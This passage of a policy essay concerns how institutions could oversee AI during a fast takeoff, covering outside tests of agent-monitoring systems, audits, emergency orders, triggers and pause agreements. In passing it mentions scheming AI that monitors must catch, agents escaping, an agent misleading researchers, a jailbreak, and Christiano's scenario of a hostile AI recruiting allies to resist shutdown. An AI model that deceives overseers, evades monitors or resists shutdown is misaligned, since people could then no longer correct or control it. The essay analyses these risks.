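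Outside testers have also found holes that the companies had missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found vulnerabilities. These systems would have to catch a scheming AI during a takeoff. A three-week test is short enough to be useful even if capability doubles every few months, and a company can fix the holes it finds without consulting anyone.

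Reviews of company documents take longer. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the report. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training at least one more model, and probably two. The report covered a period starting in late February, so an outside judgement of an event at the start of that period might have come more than eight months later, or about two doublings at the four-month rate. METR narrowed the gap by studying the newer models in its separate assessment.

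Such reviews can still change what companies say. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public document as the two had discussed. A company that wants a good review has a reason to argue more carefully, though it can stop inviting reviewers it dislikes.

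METR's terms in the autumn show this dependence. According to Brinsa, METR kept control of its conclusions but worked from records, neither requesting nor receiving access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic declined a few of its requests for data. Because of the redactions, little of what METR learned reached the public or regulators who could act on it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that outside experts work inside the leading AI companies, and he named METR as a suitable candidate. Altman supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat. McCandlish said that METR's autumn assessment was separate from this commitment but showed why it was a good idea, since reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

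An evaluator already working inside the company would not need 83 days to find out what the newest model can do, which could matter a great deal in a takeoff that lasts months. The proposal's value depends on details that a general commitment leaves open, such as whether the evaluators can talk to a regulator without the company's permission, what happens if the company ends their access, and whether they can stop anything. If they can only advise, they will add little to what the company's leaders already know. METR at least has some financial independence, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

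### Staff and boards

Employees also see events as they happen. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts shifts power to on-call staff, who let a suspicious test continue in June. In California, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Staff have less influence over decisions about pace. A shift engineer can stop a test but not a company's two-year plan, and many employees own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. As AI takes over research, managers will also need fewer people's agreement. Today they would have to listen if large numbers of researchers refused to build something, but they could carry on without those researchers if AI did the work. A software-only takeoff would therefore weaken the check from staff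 while making it more important.

A company's board, like a safety test, could slow its plans. In 2024 OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board would have the power to delay a release. That power, like most AI laws, applies mainly when a model leaves the company. Stix and colleagues propose that an oversight board and a dedicated team supervise internal deployment. These two bodies would decide who may use the newest systems and for what, with both human review and technical monitoring. The company would test each system for scheming before its staff used it, and share what it learned about capabilities and safeguards with selected government agencies.

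They suggest that governments could offer energy supplies or help with security in return for this openness. That is more promising than an appeal to goodwill, since a company in a race needs electricity and protection from foreign spies. But the deal would also give the government a reason not to slow the company down, and officials who depend on a company's progress may not want to hear about its risks.

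### Would sociotechnical safety survive the move?

Step 4 of the argument from speed is wrong to assume that a fast takeoff would reduce the value of sociotechnical work to zero. On-call rules, safety committees, anonymous reporting channels and outside reviewers are all sociotechnical measures, and people could still do useful work on them inside a company when a legislature had no time to act. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company's rules can change what happens within days.

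Only some of the sociotechnical work would move into companies. Much of the value of a law or a public consultation comes from the company not controlling it. People who lose their jobs, or live under a government the company dominates, have no seat on its safety committee. One of the two dangers Stix and colleagues described is a company's power over everybody else, which the company can't regulate itself. The work that does move is mostly about loss of control, where the company's interests overlap with the public's because Anthropic and OpenAI don't want their agents to escape.

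Even inside companies, AI governance has relied on outside institutions. Hugging Face caught the July attack, and investors' legal protections may have led to the admission about the threshold. Semafor reports that when the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed slowing down, they suggested that no single company could do it without help from regulators. A company that wants to be careful needs some assurance that its competitors will be careful too, and it can't get that assurance on its own.

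Institutions outside the company may also need to set the terms of access before takeoff starts. Anthropic gave METR access while it was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for a slower industry, so it had good reasons to look open. A company with a decisive lead, whose AI did most of its research, might have no such reasons. If the company could cancel the evaluators' contract or kept the right to redact, outsiders could lose sight of the newest models during the months when they most needed to see them.

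## What still works if capability outruns institutions?

The terms on which outsiders can examine an AI company will be easiest to settle before a takeoff begins. Many other sociotechnical measures are also easiest to arrange then, so it helps to sort them by when people have to do the work.

Measures such as security rules, audit access, liability law, whistleblower protection and pre-set triggers take a lot of work to set up but little afterwards. Once employees have a legal right to report a danger, for example, they can use it without further legislation. Other measures need a decision during the takeoff, but officials can make it quickly because they already have the legal authority. Emergency orders, aircraft groundings and shutdowns work this way. New statutes, public deliberation and changes in professional norms happen slowly, and a fast takeoff could end before they had any effect.

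| Measure | Time needed before takeoff | Time needed during takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Security and monitoring rules | Weeks inside a company, two to four years by statute | Only upkeep |
| Audit access | Months by contract, about two years by statute | Days if evaluators already work inside, 83 days for METR's review of Anthropic's August report |
| Liability law | None for existing negligence law, years for a new statute | None to deter a company, years to get a judgment |
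| Whistleblower protection | 23 months in California | Hours or days to make a report |
| Pre-set triggers | Months to agree on a measure and a consequence | Days, if someone measures continuously |
| Emergency orders | None if a suitable power exists, years if not | One to three days after a decision becomes unavoidable |
| New statutes | Two to four years | The same, or 18 days in one financial crisis |
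| Public deliberation | Months | Months |
| Professional norms | Years or decades | Years or decades |

The exact figures come from real cases, and the others are rough estimates.

Preparation also changes which delay matters most. Suppose the first sign of a danger appears six doublings of capability before the danger itself, and each doubling takes a month. A legislature that needs 36 months would act too late, but a regulator that can act in three days would have almost six months to spare, unless the company hides the sign. So for a regulator with standing authority, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than procedure.

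### Three days after the second crash

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after. The US FAA let it keep flying until 13 March, when it issued an emergency order because satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link with an earlier 737 MAX crash. It could act that fast because Congress had given it the power to issue such orders without the usual notice and hearing. It also knew which airlines flew the aircraft, and they risked losing their licences if they defied it.

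The FAA could have used the same power at any time in the 135 days since the first crash, in October 2018, but it chose to send pilots new instructions instead. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency judged the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on new software. Its emergency power shortened the time from decision to action, but officials didn't decide to use it until after a second crash. The aircraft then stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months because Boeing had to satisfy the FAA that the repairs worked.

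Financial regulators had a similar advantage in 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a power that dated from 1932 and had hardly been used since the Depression. The Treasury needed Congress's approval to spend the money it wanted for other banks. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

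A legislature can therefore occasionally pass a major law in less than three weeks. But in that case everyone could see the markets falling, and the law mainly authorised an existing department to spend money. A law against loss of control over AI would also have to define which systems it covers, what counts as dangerous and who checks. Legislatures can also cut back emergency powers after they are used. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single company.

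### Switching off Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government used existing authority to restrict two AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive the company received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reports that Anthropic could not easily tell American users from foreign ones at scale, so it disabled both models for every customer.

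The Commerce Department could move quickly because of the kind of order it chose. Just Security identified the likely legal basis as a 2018 export-control law that lets Commerce privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had already sent such letters to American companies that exported chips and chip-making equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

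Export law fits AI models badly, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, which would have fit better, but the Trump administration rescinded that plan in May 2025.

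Anthropic had an interest in the dispute, but its objections were specific. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The jailbreak had been used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

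Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 to only a few trusted partners at first. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. So an emergency power can influence companies that never receive an order.

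The episode shows that a government can get a leading AI model withdrawn worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence that officials could stop a software-only takeoff, because an order that restricts only foreigners leaves American staff free to use a model to build its successor. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees with access to the weights and weakest for the millions of customers who lost access. Export law could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but it would be a crude way to control what the laboratory builds.

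Officials may also leave powers unused. S&P Global reports that the same agency had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, such as chip-making equipment and subsea cables. The agency also had not added anyone to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008.

### Preparing while the evidence is incomplete

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper makes three groups of proposals.

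One group of measures would help governments see what AI companies are doing. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their methods improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending breakdown would help researchers estimate whether progress could sustain itself. Companies would also disclose how they decide to expand internal use of a new system. Independent evaluators could test systems before internal deployment or work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

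Another group of measures would help governments steer or constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could allow development to continue only if automated research is well monitored, or limit how much capability may increase in a given period. They could work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular workloads, and require developers to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. Because fear of a rival's sudden lead could provoke conflict, Chan and colleagues also want countries to share incidents, clarify how they would deter one another and run war games.

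The remaining proposals would prepare society. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control. They would put safeguards on their own use of AI and make sure citizens have AI tools good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses.

Physical defences need an especially early start. AI could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and deliver it to each person. Computer security may be easier to improve during a takeoff because AI can speed up both attack and defence, though someone still has to install the fixes.

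Many of these proposals would need legislation. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, about 21 months after their paper came out. California took 23 months to get from its first frontier AI bill to a weaker law in force. Governments could start war games, emergency planning and funding for independent measurement at once, without waiting for a new regulator.

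### Triggers and what they measure

Officials with a suitable power still have to decide when to use it, and triggers agreed in advance can settle part of that argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, proposes a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without one, people might treat each modest advance as normal and never agree that something serious had begun.

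Much depends on how people measure "half the labour". Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, but in August it completed only 26% of the company's research and development with just high-level supervision. A 50% trigger based on code would have gone off by then, while one based on research would not. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. A regulator that watched only the research measure could have missed much of this acceleration, because AI was speeding up people who still directed the work.

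Using several measures makes a miss less likely but causes more false alarms. Suppose there are three, each with a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous speed-up and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. If any one can set off the trigger, the chance of detection is 94% and the chance of a false alarm is 27%. If two have to cross their limits, the figures are 65% and 3%. A government could use both rules, sending in outside reviewers when one measure crosses its limit and ordering a pause when two do. The real improvement would be smaller, since one company would probably supply the data for all three measures and a mistake in its records could affect them all.

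A trigger also needs a clear consequence. When Anthropic came close to its own threshold for accelerated research, the immediate result was an evaluation. The FAA's order worked because airlines knew exactly what they had to stop doing.

### Laws with a default

Triggers can also apply to slow regulators. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, wants Congress to write specific duties and firm deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Her precedent is a 1984 law in which Congress set dates after which companies could no longer bury untreated hazardous waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. A delay by the agency would have triggered a ban, so companies had a reason to want the standards on time.

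When technical standards for the EU's AI Act were late, legislators postponed the duties that depended on them. A default rule could instead have temporarily restricted high-risk systems while the standards were missing. Legislators could postpone that restriction too, but they would have to do so openly and take the blame.

Kornbluh also favors detailed statutes because they would leave less to the discretion of officials whom the president can remove. Congress has usually passed vague laws and left independent agencies to interpret them, an approach that she says already suffered from industry capture and slow procedure. The Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, so that enforcement would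 not depend on one agency.

She sees recent proposals in Congress as a start. By her account, one would require the biggest AI companies to maintain a reliable way to shut down their strongest systems. Another would have government-chosen testers check models before release or broad internal use. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give government experts six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold in that time, which is much less than it would grow during the EU's process but still a lot for one set of standards to cover.

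Precise rules in detailed laws can quickly become obsolete, a weakness that Dickinson and Frazier criticised. Kornbluh partly avoids this by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the technical standard to experts. Her plan would still need a regulator with enough staff. She puts the annual budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

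### Deliberation before there is a hurry

Public deliberation is harder to speed up. Andrew Maynard's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, examines how well existing methods would cope with the AI 2027 scenario. An OpenAI research tool drafted the text and Maynard reviewed and edited it, so readers should check its claims before relying on them.

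The methods come from a field called responsible innovation. An influential 2013 framework sets out four practices: anticipating possible consequences, including the people affected, questioning one's own assumptions, and changing course in response to what one learns. Maynard argues that these practices assume time to think, openness and collective deliberation. In the scenario AI 2027, capability jumps every month, laboratories keep their breakthroughs secret and governments race one another. Ethics boards, public engagement and voluntary principles could not work well under those conditions. Maynard concludes that responsible innovation is insufficient alone, but not obsolete.

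Maynard compares the methods with one scenario, not a real case, but the mismatch is plausible. It affects the four practices differently. People can think ahead at any time, and AI 2027 is an attempt to do so. Governments could consult the public now about which emergency powers they should have over AI companies, what evidence should justify using them, and when they should lapse. Changing course is the practice most likely to fail during a fast takeoff, but standing authority or a trigger agreed in advance could make it possible. A citizens' assembly would then influence an emergency decision without meeting during the emergency.

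Such preparation can disappear before anyone needs it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order early in 2025. A president can issue an executive order faster than Congress can pass a statute, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

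### Which problems can wait for better AI

A sceptic might argue that most of this preparation is unnecessary. If superhuman AI is hostile, institutions will not save anyone, and if it does what people want, they can ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They think most work on nanotechnology can wait, and that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, researchers who search for drugs by hand today will add little to what it finds later.

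But some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control the more powerful AI that might have restored the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have power.

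Other opportunities to act disappear early. Leaders' terms of office usually last years, so voters and boards may choose the people who will govern a takeoff long before it starts. The United States and China could agree now that whichever gets superhuman AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, although the average share is the same. Once one had won, it would have no reason to offer the deal. AI researchers can still collectively refuse to work for companies that cross certain limits, but they will lose that influence when AI can do their jobs.

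The hard part is guessing the order in which AI will gain abilities. A government might leave biological defence to future AI, then find that models can help design a pathogen before anyone has working safeguards. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation has little downside if the danger never comes. That is true of emergency plans and training for officials, but less so of a standing power to shut down companies, which people can abuse even if no takeoff happens.

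### Can AI speed up institutions?

Officials could use AI to help them keep up with AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain cannot easily use the most powerful public models. Governments could change their purchasing rules, negotiate confidentiality terms with developers and train staff in advance. Otherwise officials might spend the fastest months of a takeoff waiting for permission to use tools that the companies they regulate already have.

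How much time AI would save in making rules depends on which parts of the work it can do. Suppose that a new rule takes 36 months, half for analysis and drafting and half for bargaining, votes and legal notice periods. If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the total falls to about 20 months, which is still long enough for five doublings of capability if each takes four months. Even if AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the rule would take 18 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that new institutions and treaties could take years to negotiate even with superhuman AI's help, because people still have to reach agreement.

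AI could help more with emergency orders, where the legal procedure is already short and officials mostly lack evidence. It could search a company's records for signs like those that OpenAI's managers missed before the Hugging Face attack. Officials would need a suitable model ready, as Hugging Face's investigators did, and a reason to trust it. A model from the company under investigation would be a poor choice, and a model that tends to agree with its user could make a hasty official more confident.

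### Broad powers and narrow rules

People who write rules early have to guess what the danger will look like, a version of Collingridge's dilemma. The first draft of the EU's AI Act did not define general-purpose models, and the Commerce Department had to stretch export rules to cover Fable 5. A law against agents that copy themselves to outside computers would not cover an agent that stays in place and misleads the researchers who rely on it.

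A broad power to pause dangerous AI development would cover both cases, but officials could also use it for other reasons. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The Fable order shows how hard it would be for outsiders to tell whether this was happening. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House before Commerce acted. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. Commerce may have had good evidence, but its letter gave no details.

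Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring written reasons, applying the same criteria to every company, and making each order expire unless a court confirms it. A takeoff would strain these safeguards too. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held progress back, the pace could rise tenfold within about 18 months. A 30-day order would then span about ten months of progress at today's pace. If judges needed more than 30 days to learn how the technology works, they would have to approve orders they did not understand or let justified ones lapse. So they would need technical advisers and access to secret evidence before the first case arrived.

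## Can institutions slow the takeoff itself?

The speed of takeoff depends partly on decisions. Companies choose how much of their computing power to use for building stronger models, and governments could limit that amount, control the supply of chips or forbid some kinds of training. The argument from speed leaves out these decisions because it assumes that institutions can prepare for takeoff but not change it.

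A slowdown would not have to be drastic to help. In the earlier example, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven gave an institution with a 36-month lag just enough time to respond, even when outsiders saw the first sign of danger six months late.

If takeoff can be slowed, a higher chance of a fast one can also make some sociotechnical work more valuable. Suppose a campaign to slow development has a 10% chance of preventing a takeoff that would otherwise be fast, and makes no difference if takeoff would be slow anyway. Someone who puts the chance of a slow takeoff without the campaign at 60% should give the campaign a 4% chance of preventing a fast one. If they lower their estimate to 20%, that figure doubles to 8%. In the argument from speed, the same change cut the value of sociotechnical work to a third.

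The weak point is the assumption that the campaign's chance of success stays at 10%. A law that slows development has to pass a legislature, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for that. If the evidence for a fast takeoff also cuts the chance of success to 5%, the two effects cancel out.

### From pacing to prohibition

Calls for a slower takeoff grew in the second half of 2026. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei also argued for slowing down in the September essay that proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises Amodei's case as a trade-off in which slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability research and testing.

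Others want to ban superintelligent AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. A ban needs a definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply before anyone has built it, whereas a rule about pace can refer to existing things, such as chips.

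The AI Futures Project has made some of the most specific proposals about pace. The table draws on Gan's summary of them.

| Proposal | Example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on stronger models | All computing serves customers | That no computing trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing |
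| Older models for AI research | Researchers use models from nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use |
| Cap on risk | 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's computing for research on stronger models, compared with about half in Gan's full-speed scenario. The risk cap would adapt best to new evidence but is the hardest to check. METR criticised how Anthropic described a speed-up of 1.97, and nobody has even a comparable measurement of the chance of catastrophe.

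### Christiano's case for slowing early

Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now says that AI has progressed far faster than he expected. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

In the first lecture, Christiano described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and people who want to stop them are powerless. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes precautions will make it much lower but still thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence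 within a year was perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down.

These numbers are Christiano's personal judgements. He said in the lecture that he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, and that somebody else might say 10% or 90%. His numbers are roughly consistent with one another. A one-third chance of superintelligence followed by even odds of a takeover gives about 17%, and he told Patel that the risk at full speed was well above 10%.

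He does not expect AI progress to slow by itself soon. In the second lecture, he said there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If people want a slower takeoff, they will have to bring it about, and he thinks that waiting until the danger is obvious would make this much harder. If a company paused with a very powerful model, thieves might steal the model or its methods, and the company would then be racing against them. Companies may also assess risk too poorly to notice that things are going wrong.

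The AI could make a late shutdown harder. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's argument that a hostile system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

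Christiano would slow AI development now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for people to stop later. In particular, he wants companies to pause their work on better algorithms, saying "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Most of what he wants people to build during the slowdown is sociotechnical.

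The handling of the Hugging Face attack supports his doubts about risk assessment, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue. His worry about theft is more open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up during a pause, but agrees that theft could be a much bigger problem. In that case a pause helps only if companies use it to improve their security, because it also gives thieves more time.

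Common Dreams quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the technology. A pause on stronger models would do little to reduce that danger, because governments and companies can already use existing systems for surveillance and manipulation.

### What a slower pace buys

Gan, who teaches at Texas A&M University, wrote three papers in November 2026 that share one model of takeoff. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output himself.

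In the model, takeoff starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Companies use half their computing for research into stronger models, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Total computing doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing for research only doubles the speed of research, but better models also speed it up, by a factor of ten over the whole takeoff. The first half of the capability scale therefore takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

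The chance of catastrophe in any month, given that none has happened yet, is approximately

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*K*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, *k* is the danger of each step up, and *K* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down exposes the world to *h* for more months at each capability level, but people reach each level with more safety knowledge. During a pause *v* is zero, so only *h* remains, and safety research keeps reducing it.

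A year of safety research at the usual 5% of a company's computing cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If the company used all of its computing for safety, the danger would halve about every three months instead of every eight. Twenty times the computing speeds up safety research less than threefold, so calendar time matters as well as computing.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap risk at roughly 1% a month and to delay the takeoff by no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap would mean halving it nearly six times, which would take 17 months if the company used all its computing power for safety research. The company has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay. So the regulator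 can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

The policy Gan favours starts with safety research alone. The company then repeats its original full-speed schedule, which takes a much smaller share of its computing because the total has grown. After a year, an eighth of its computing can do what half did before. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. Few companies could survive that without outside support. At the productivity he assumes, another version of the policy needs 7.5 months of safety research first, and customers lose about 4%.

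The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the model is better evidence of how delay affects risk than of how large the risk is. Its results also depend on knowledge gained from weaker AI systems continuing to protect people from stronger ones. If much of that knowledge goes out of date, early research helps less, and patient agents are an obvious way this could happen.

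### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan applies the model to three competing companies, which go through takeoff in 18 months. If a rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint benefit, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

Companies race because each hopes to win the commercial prize for arriving first and because each bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause. Gan estimates that the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and coordination, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. He adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose to spend half of their computing on research, so the racing speed is an assumption rather than a result.

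If only one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets a fraction of the benefit. Devoting computing to safety can't replace a limit on speed either. Making every company use a quarter of its computing for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the companies still race. The White House accord would not slow the race either, because it sets no limit on speed.

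Halving the share of computing that goes to research delays the end of takeoff by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because total computing keeps growing. A limit set at a fixed percentage would have less effect every month.

Company leaders' statements fit this picture. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay urging the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. He complained that the heads of AI companies do not want to hear this and will act only if others do. Gan's results partly excuse these leaders, but also suggest that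 they would gain a lot from an agreement.

### Agreements between rival countries

The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would get ahead. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a great deal. It is fairly pessimistic about whether countries can do this in practice, and more so about international agreements than domestic regulation.

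Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies the objection. In its scenario, the follower country is six months behind the leader and gets about four-fifths of its progress from learning what the leader has done. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader could stay ahead by using only about 1% of its computing on stronger models. That result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

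If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%. A two-year pause lowers it to 7% if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country then completes its own takeoff, the chance after a two-year pause is 79%. A pause therefore needs an agreement about what happens afterwards.

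Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to keep. A country that secretly restarts its research has more chips every month, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to find a violation within that time, so the countries spend more and more on monitoring. After about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out any agreement. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

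At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32% of secret restarts in time. In the model, this is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught loses its advantage. A 90% chance of catching a violation would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as the gains would justify, even at the start. Gan admits he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, so these dates show only how the pressures interact.

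They are still a challenge for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. The five-year pause is about three times as long as the 19 months that cooperation can last in Gan's example. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He expects the world to be transformed even with the slowdown, with the economy potentially doubling every year.

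Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Christiano's pause on algorithms would therefore be much harder to verify between countries than a limit on computing power.

Talks between the two governments have not reached limits of either kind. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI.

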